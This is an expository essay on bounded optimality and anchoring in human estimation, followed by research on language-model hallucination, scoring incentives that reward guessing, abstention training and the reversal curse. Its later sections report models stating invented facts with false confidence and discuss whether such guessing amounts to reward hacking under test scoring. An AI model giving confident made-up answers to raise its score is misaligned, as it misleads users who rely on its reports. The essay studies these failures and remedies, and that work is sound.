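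### The best program for a given machine

Horvitz applied the term "bounded optimality" to a system that picks, from the methods available to it, the one whose result is worth most after allowing for the cost of delay. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best method for each problem also takes time, and can be harder than the problem itself. They therefore apply the standard to the whole program rather than to each decision. A program l is bounded-optimal if it achieves the maximum of

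V(l, M, E)

over all programs that can run on the machine M. E is the set of environments that the program may meet, with a probability for each, and V is how well the program does on average in them.

Chess shows why Russell and Subramanian set the standard this way. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move but lose on time. It makes little sense to demand that a program always play the best move promptly, because no program for an ordinary computer can. But among all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which one, so their standard is stricter than the test for a design flaw, which considers only available designs.

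They also prove a result for tasks in which each unit of time spent lowers the value of the answer by the same amount, c, as when a taxi is waiting. If a machine has several procedures for producing an answer, each with a known running time t and average quality q, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct.

### How many steps are worth taking

This result applies to anchoring if we treat "adjust once", "adjust twice" and so on as separate procedures. People have no builders, so "design" here means the mind's way of making estimates, including its rule for when to stop.

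Suppose the anchor is 40 units from the true value, each step removes 20% of the remaining error, and each unit of error adds a penalty of 1. After n steps, the remaining error is 40 × 0.8^n. The total penalty is this error plus the penalty for the time spent.

| Steps | Remaining error | Gain from the last step | Total cost at 2 per step | Total cost at 4 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | – | 40.0 | 40.0 |
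| 1 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 24.4 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 33.1 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 22.4 | 36.4 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 38.7 |

When each step carries a penalty of 2, the seventh step is just worth taking and the eighth is not, so the best policy leaves an error of about 8. When the penalty is 4, the best policy stops after four steps and leaves an error of about 16. Both errors are reasonable mistakes, because any other number of steps would have made the total of error and penalties higher.

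Someone who stops after two steps when each costs 2 has a flawed stopping rule. The third step would have gained 5.1, and stopping early raises the total cost from 22.4 to 29.6. The limit on time does not explain this, since a better use of the same time was available. Stopping after six steps adds only about 0.1 to the total, too little for any realistic experiment to distinguish it from the best policy.

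The example assumes that the person knows how far the estimate is from the truth, but anyone who knew that could give the right answer. A real person has to choose one number of steps for a whole class of questions. If the anchor is 40 units off on average, and each step counts as much as 2 units of error, seven is still the best fixed number. On a question where the anchor is 80 units off, seven steps leave an error of 16.8. A few more steps would have been worthwhile there, but the person had no way to know this. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for such cases because it is based on the policy's average results.

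A fixed number of steps also leads to the testable prediction that the remaining error will grow in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth. If people could instead sense their remaining error and stopped once it fell below 10, they would end up about equally close to the truth wherever they began. Starting from 80 units away, they would take ten steps and leave an error of 8.6, almost the same as from 40 units away.

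### Predicting when the bus will leave

Most anchoring experiments ask about things people know little about, so the effect of the anchor is hard to separate from the effect of ignorance. Lieder and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching participants what they needed to know. Participants read about a commuter who takes the same bus every morning, saw the timetable and ten past departures, and practised with feedback. They then made twenty predictions of when the commuter would leave, given when he reached the stop.

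Every prediction was worth up to 100 points, and 100 points were worth one cent. There was no deadline, but participants lost either nothing or 30 points for each second they took, and either nothing or 10 points for each unit of error. Everyone went through all four combinations of these penalties, in random order and with a different commuter each time.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people online and kept the 24 who showed they understood the task. They gave them no anchor. The participants overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, as if they had started from a guess of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the true delay.

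The researchers recruited 60 people for the second experiment and kept 43. Before each prediction, these participants had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, the anchor, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. Predictions averaged 12.1 minutes with the later anchor and 10.0 with the earlier one. The next table gives the average adjustment as a percentage of the distance from the estimated starting point to the truth.

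| What cost points | Own starting guess | Anchor provided |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for time, as the model predicts. The size of the adjustment changed when the researchers changed the penalty for time, even though the participants' minds and their knowledge of buses stayed the same. At least part of the bias therefore depends on how much time people choose to spend.

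It is less clear that they chose well. In the "time only" condition, errors carried no penalty, so thinking could not earn points and the highest-scoring policy was to click anywhere at once. People still moved about a fifth of the way to the truth. Perhaps they cared about being right, or were following a habit that usually serves them well. Either way, points alone did not determine when they stopped. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that with two levels of each penalty, they could not tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

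Some of the gap between 57.8% and 100% is irreducible error, because the researchers drew each departure time at random from the times that were possible after the commuter's arrival, and even an ideal predictor could not have known it exactly. Such a predictor would also overestimate the shortest delays and underestimate the longest, which explains some of the tendency for the bias to grow with the distance from the starting point. The differences between the four conditions are therefore better evidence for the model than any single percentage.

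In the second experiment's sample story, the buses ran 20 minutes apart, which would put the two anchors about 20 minutes apart too. But the starting points that the researchers estimated from people's answers were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, only three minutes apart. The participants may have given the suggested time some weight without starting from it.

### Why start from a random number?

A person could choose the best time to stop adjusting an estimate and still have no good reason to start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Someone who ignored the wheel and began with a rough guess might reach a better estimate in the same time. If so, anchoring on the wheel would be a design flaw.

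One defence of relying on a starting number is that figures mentioned in ordinary conversation are often informative. If a colleague asks whether a repair will cost more than £400, the figure is probably a clue to the price. People who treat such figures as clues will usually do well, and the habit may persist in a laboratory where the figure is uninformative. Relying on the figure may also take the least effort for somebody with no better number in mind. There is some evidence that people can be selective about which figures they use. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler found in 1997 that an anchor affected estimates only when it was related in meaning to the quantity being estimated.

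This defence is weaker for the original experiment, because the participants watched the wheel spin. Lieder and his co-authors consider it an open question whether people choose their anchors rationally. An experimenter could settle it by giving people a relevant number and an irrelevant one together and seeing which they start from.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

The conversational defence is one of several ways to explain a wrong answer without calling people irrational. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West sorted these explanations into four kinds, across the whole range of tasks where people depart from the textbook answer.

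| Explanation | What it would mean for anchoring |
|---|---|
| Performance error | The person's attention or memory lapsed for a moment |
| Computational limit | The correct method needs more mental capacity than the person has |
| Wrong norm | The psychologist is judging the answer by the wrong standard |
| Different reading of the task | The person took the anchor as a hint and answered sensibly on that basis |

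A computational limit produces resource errors. The bottom two rows are close to test faults, since the problem is in the marking or the question. None of the four rows covers a simple lack of knowledge, which Lieder and colleagues tried to control for with ten past departures.

Stanovich and West tested the explanations by looking at differences between people. If wrong answers came only from momentary lapses, someone who slipped on one task would be no more likely than anyone else to slip on another. Yet in a study that Hitchcock (2000) describes in a review of Stanovich's work, the same people took four kinds of reasoning test, and their scores were modestly but reliably correlated for every pair of tests except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. Across a broader set of eight measures, Stanovich and West reported correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40.

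Stanovich and West looked for computational limits by comparing reasoning scores with measures of general ability, most often scores on the American college admission test. If the correct answer demands a lot of mental capacity, people with more capacity should give it more often. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks. Squared, these figures mean that intelligence accounts for between 4% and 12% of the variation in scores, so other causes could explain much of the rest. Stanovich and West also thought that an unexpected pattern could show that the standard for a correct answer was wrong or that people had understood the task differently. The official answer is worth checking if the most able people reject it more often than others do.

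This evidence is limited in what it can show about causes. People with high test scores may also have studied more statistics, so differences between them and others could reflect experience as well as capacity. It is also unclear whether rationality and intelligence are empirically distinct, which Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) still treated as an open question in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*.

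None of the eight measures was an anchoring task, but the same reasoning applies. Momentary lapses would scatter people's estimates in all directions, whereas the median estimates shifted towards the number on the wheel. Letting people see the wheel spin was also a good precaution against their reading the number as a hint, though some may still have done so. The remaining possibilities are a limit on time or capacity, and a real flaw in how people make estimates.

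### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) presents a way to understand human thought as the best use of limited computational resources. The researcher specifies the problem, lists the available mental operations and how much of those resources each one uses, works out the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Kahneman joked in 1981 that defenders of human rationality had an excuse for every apparent error, and this method might seem to add another. A critic can object that almost any behaviour can come out as optimal under the right assumptions about resource use.

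The worked example shows how easily this could happen, because every number of steps in the table is the best choice at some cost. Stopping after two steps was a flaw when each step cost 2, but it is the best policy at any cost between 5.12 and 6.4. An evaluator who did not know the cost and was determined to defend the person could assume it was 6 and report that the behaviour was optimal.

The worry also applies to the published model. The researchers estimated its number of steps by fitting it to data from earlier experiments. The best fit was 29 steps in one experiment and 8 in another. In a third, it was 5 steps without a reward for accuracy and 1,000 with one. They point out that the model can often replace a few large steps with many small ones, so the counts mean little on their own. This explanation is fair, but it also shows how easily the model can fit different results. One commentary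 on Lieder and Griffiths' article raised a related doubt about whether models that count mental steps in this way balance performance against resource use at all.

A good reply is to estimate the costs from one set of answers and use them to predict another. Suppose somebody stops after two steps and the evaluator infers a cost of 6 per step. If the penalty for errors then doubles, a person who really faces that cost should take five steps, while a person with a fixed habit of taking two will still take two. In the bus experiments, the researchers likewise set the costs in advance and predicted which way the adjustments would change, so the result could have contradicted the model.

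The researchers also tried to predict answers to questions with a provided anchor from answers to questions where people generate their own. One question of the second kind asks for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for which many Americans start from the figure at sea level. The researchers estimated the number of steps from these self-generated anchors and took the step size from another experiment. The model predicted an adjustment of about 44% whether or not people received a reward for accuracy, consistent with an earlier finding that such rewards had no effect on questions with a provided anchor.

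According to the model, this is because people often have little idea whether the true value lies above or below a provided anchor, so extra steps go in both directions and barely improve the estimate. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that rewards for accuracy increase adjustment when people are confident about the direction. So the failure of Tversky and Kahneman's payments does not show that people were unable to try harder, since trying harder may not have helped.

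These predictions show that the model could not fit every possible result, but they do not prove that people stop adjusting at the best point. A person who always took half the best number of steps would also adjust more when errors had worse consequences and less when delays did. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure how long a mental step takes and how much it improves the estimate, and nobody can yet observe such steps directly.

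### Do people adjust in steps at all?

The calculation also depends on whether anchoring comes from adjustments that end too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another cause, a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. In its five studies, a total of 2,861 participants made estimates after considering an informative anchor. In one study, people saw a product and its price, then stated the price at which a different version would be equally attractive.

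If people are reluctant in this way, giving them more time would not remove the whole bias, because they would still avoid moving far from the starting number. Whether this reluctance is a flaw would depend on how often large moves are right. A cautious estimator does well when starting numbers are usually close to the truth, but does badly when someone chooses them to mislead, as a seller might in a negotiation.

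Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the idea of adjustment more directly in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They turned it into a formal model of what should happen when people have less time to move away from an anchor. In a preregistered study that used time pressure, they found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from the anchor.

This counts against the simple model in the worked example, where each step brings the estimate closer to the truth. It counts less strongly against the model of Lieder and colleagues, where a step can move the estimate toward or away from the truth, but that model still depends on the anchor's influence fading as people take more steps. If such steps turned out to play no part in anchoring, the stopping rule would no longer explain the bias, and evaluators would need another reason to call it a reasonable mistake.

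## Language models that invent facts they rarely or never saw

Language models are programs that learn to write from an enormous amount of text. When they don't know an answer, they tend to make up a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. They could often decline to answer instead, unlike participants in the anchoring experiments, who had to give an estimate however little they knew.

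Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute invented facts to both stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. In post-training, its builders adjust it to be more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true, and that the errors survive post-training because most tests reward guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added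 new measurements.

### From writing statements to checking them

The theory compares writing with the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. The researchers assume that the training text contains no errors.

A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Then

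err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the proportion of statements it misclassifies in the Is-It-Valid task. The miscalibration term δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts and the share of true text it accepts.

The factor of 2 arises for both kinds of classifier error. If the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects true statements that make up 10% of true text, and so 5% of the task. If δ is zero, 10% of the model's output must also be statements the classifier rejects. True statements can account for little of this, because each has probability at most 1/|E| and there are only |V| of them. The rest, nearly 10%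 of the output, is false.

In the birthday example, suppose a model has never read when a certain person was born and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the classification task, so err_iiv is 1/2. The classifier accepts nothing from the model or from true text, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

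The bound is informative only if there are many more plausible errors than valid answers. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. The bound is also uninformative unless δ is small. They argue that pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

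Some models avoid errors by having a large δ. A model that always writes "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only repeats sentences from error-free training text. But both imitate the text as a whole poorly. The second gives no probability to the many true statements missing from its training text.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the first version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, treats anything the source of the training text contains as a "fact". A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows E to be any set of errors, so it can deal with statements that are actually false.

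### Counting the facts that appear once

The model's error rate on birthdays depends on how many it has never seen, which nobody can count directly. A method from Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives an estimate. Suppose a collector has picked 100 mushrooms, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the basket. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mushroom belongs to a new species is 12/100. This is also the chance that a mushroom taken at random from the 100 belongs to a species not found among the other 99, since that happens only if it is one of the 12.

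Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements would also be about such people. The model has to guess their birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

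The full bound for birthdays holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for bad luck in the sample and can be large. The next table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

| Training examples | Allowance for bad luck | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 90 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
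| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The usual summary, that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, is therefore approximately right when the amount of data is very large. Experiments by Miao and Kearns reportedly agree, for the most part, with the predicted relationship.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorises every birthday it sees, even once, and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else. With enough data, its error rate is just under 20%. All its errors concern people it has never read about, so the theory does not require a model to get the singletons wrong. The singletons only help to estimate how often such people come up. Real models may also forget birthdays they saw once, which would raise their error rate.

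The training text gives no information about an unseen birthday, so the proof can treat the date as if somebody chose it after training ended. No design could do better than chance on such a date. Not knowing it is therefore a reasonable mistake, and the remedy is to give the model a text that contains the date, such as an obituary.

### Five causes of error

Kalai and colleagues discuss five causes of error, one of which is arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The five causes fit the definitions of knowledge error, resource error and design flaw roughly as follows.

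| Cause | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | A birthday missing from the training text | Knowledge error |
| Poor models | A model that takes account of only the last two words | Design flaw, if a better design is available |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | Resource error |
| Unfamiliar inputs | "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" | Knowledge error, unless another design would cope after the same training |
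| Errors in the data | A conspiracy theory that the training text repeats | Knowledge error, unless another design would have discounted it |

The classic example of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". It uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, each time. If its only other option is "his mind", it is wrong with probability 1 − q for the woman and q for the man, which averages to one half whatever q is. Training on more text would not lower this error rate. Using more of the preceding words would, but the amount of data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

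Failing to decrypt a message is a resource error only in a limited sense, since decryption may take more computing time than anyone will ever have. A well-designed system would fail too, but it could report the failure.

Invented references are harder to classify as reasonable mistakes or design flaws. Most publications appear several times in the training text, on personal web pages and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. The researchers suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the invented titles come from a design flaw, since databases are easily available.

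### How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?

A letter-counting question contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and told it to give only the number, if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

The paper classifies this as a poor-model error. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, the paper concludes that R1 is the better model for this task.

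But R1 differed from V3 in its training and also wrote much more before answering, whereas V3 had instructions to give only the number. An evaluator could separate these two effects by letting V3 spell out the word first. If V3 then counted correctly, its earlier mistake would be a resource error caused by the limit on its output. If it still failed, its design would be the more likely cause.

Adding a sentence to the training text saying that DEEPSEEK has one D would probably correct the answer, so this is also a knowledge error by definition. But it is not a reasonable mistake, because a well-designed system would not need to read the answer first.

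### Facts that a model holds but does not state

A model may have learned the answer to an ordinary factual question even when it gets the question wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for this in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. They used about 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label an artist recorded for. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

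They then measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, across all such pairs. They compared two kinds of score. The external scores used the model's output probabilities, including the probability of replying "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal activity.

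One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, and the internal classifier ranked all eight correctly.

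On average, the internal score showed 40% more knowledge than the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Excluding questions where the model had given the correct answer in other words reduced this to 7.2%.

An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers would probably conclude that the model lacked the facts and needed more training text. In these cases the training had left some trace of the answer, and a thousand further attempts did not bring it out. The problem seems to lie in how the model gets from what it has stored to what it writes, which is part of its design. (A model that can recall a fact in one direction only is a related case.)

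A design flaw also requires that a better design be available, and the evidence for that is weaker. When Gekhman and colleagues let the classifier choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them, but adding a missing answer requires already having it. Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing it, just as people can recognise a name they could not recall. The study covered only fairly small models because of the computing it required.

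### Why a guess sounds certain

Stating a birthday confidently is a separate mistake from not knowing it. A calibrated base model, one that has only been pretrained, may give each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects its ignorance. But it answers by sampling one date, and the resulting sentence, such as "Kalai's birthday is 3 July", doesn't show that the model gave the other 364 dates the same probability.

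Post-training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know" when no date stands out. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large because it would not imitate ordinary text.

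"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing after post-training because of how people score them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by answering, so even a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than the zero it would get for abstaining.

Now let each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

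p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the *Nature* version has the right figure.) A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should abstain.

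| Probability of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Such scoring can make a more careful model look worse. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

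A scoring rule that gives the more careful model a lower mark is a fault in the test, but it becomes part of the model's design when builders use it for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how this happens with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A model training on them gets no credit for any reply without the right number, so training favours producing numbers and never favours declining to answer. The people whose ratings guide post-training may add to the problem, because they often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

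### Rewarding "I don't know"

If scoring during training causes the overconfidence, changing the reward should reduce it, even if the model learns no new facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model that rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers also gave 1 for expressing uncertainty, so only wrong answers received 0. After this training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of advanced science. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value.

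Under this reward, a model could get full marks by never answering. The researchers explain that their model still answered when confident because abstaining only when unsure was the smallest change in its behaviour that would earn the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

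These results suggest that confident invention often comes from a design flaw, because a different training reward reduces it without supplying the missing facts. Whether it is a flaw depends on what the model is for. Always guessing is the better design for a quiz with no penalty for errors. For most other uses, a made-up birthday is worse than no answer, so inventing one is a flaw even though it is reasonable for a model not to know a date it has never seen.

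### How often recent models guess

Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from the second half of 2025. They then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. The following percentages are calculated from the scores they report with no penalty and with a one-point penalty, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

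| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Abstained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard cut Grok 4's wrong answers by 32 points and its right answers by 13, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Scoring also affects how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy but second with a one-point penalty, just ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

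Under the proposed "open rubrics", the question itself states how errors count. When the question stated the one-point penalty, all four models scored higher than before, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. Some of the guessing had therefore come from not knowing the rules. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They had been told the rules and still answered too often, so the test was not at fault here.

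Questions about things that do not exist test abstention more cleanly, because no amount of knowledge could supply an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names. The models had to classify each microbe and could reply "NA" if they did not know the species. GPT-5-nano made up an answer for 0.5% of the names and Llama 3.2 3B for 92%. The low rate is impressive only if the model also answers questions about real species, since a model that always replied "NA" would score perfectly on the invented ones.

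A model that knows more is not necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy on the test up to then. But when the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, which would mean it answered a little under 40% of all the questions incorrectly.

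### Is the architecture to blame instead?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute invented facts to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, rather than to incentives. A transformer must always produce some continuation of the text it receives. They argue that its probabilities reflect how words occur together rather than knowledge of facts, so it cannot detect when it lacks a fact. On their view, better scoring would only train it to write "I don't know" where that phrase fits a familiar pattern.

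Their evidence comes from a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks the model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that the oracle prevented all false answers and that changes to incentives, prompts or fine-tuning could not.

The Oracle adds a source of facts as well as a new component. Because it changes experience and design together, it does not show that the architecture was the cause. Transformers also probably have something to guide abstention. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier could often tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity, and the abstentions that Qwen3-8B learned were not random. A model that has to produce text can still abstain, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation.

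Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they doubt that incentives alone could remove every hallucination. A model can abstain at the right times only if it has good signs of its own uncertainty. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that current signs are poor or that models use them poorly. Kalai and his co-authors do not seem to have replied directly. Their bound holds for any calibrated model, whatever its architecture, so replacing the transformer would not be enough to escape it. They also accept that a poor model can cause hallucinations, as with invented references.

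Their own argument is also incomplete, because it proves that guessing raises scores under the usual scoring but doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models results from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point and describes an experiment to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge. The experiment compares requests involving obscure but real works with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response is different.

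Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are also limited, because users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that abstains correctly when the penalty is stated must otherwise infer that a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit could do more harm than one about an acronym.

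## Language models that learn a fact in one direction only

A language model can be trained on a fact many times and still fail a question that reverses the order in which the fact was stated. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer who or what B is. OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

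The obvious explanation is missing knowledge, in that the training text may rarely state the fact in the other order. Articles about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few sentences start with her and then name him. A fact that occurs only once in the training text, the kind that the singleton rate counts, appears in only one order. The researchers did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they could not check this explanation on real celebrities and used invented people instead.

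### Facts that no model had read before

The researchers used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of new text. The name always came before the description for 30 of the people and after it for another 30. The researchers trained the model on 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, and then tested it with questions in new wordings.

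| Order in training | Correct when the question kept the order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then asked a question containing the description, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the set. The researchers had also included 30 people whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping the model would learn the pattern and apply it to everyone else, but it did not. Using larger models, a different family of models or a training set of 40,000 documents made no difference.

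Berglund and colleagues wrote the training set, so they knew that the model had been trained thirty times on a statement of who Daphne Barrington was. Its answers to the forward questions show that it had learned many of the facts in the set. Each description fits only one person, so the reversed sentence would have told a human reader nothing new. The model's failure on the reversed questions therefore cannot be explained by a fact missing from its training. The failure may still meet the definition of a knowledge error if adding the reversed sentence would have corrected it.

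The results for real celebrities are harder to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair, it named the child 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts was right. But the second figure covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, which would make the reverse direction look worse even if the model's gaps were random. Berglund and colleagues call any conclusions from this experiment somewhat tentative.

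### Why the link runs one way

Next-word training updates a model so that each word becomes more probable given the words before it. Training on a sentence that gives Daphne Barrington's name and then her description therefore raises the probability of the description given the name. The update does not depend on the probability of the name given the description, which is a different quantity. Berglund and colleagues offer this as a sketch of an explanation and call the update "myopic".

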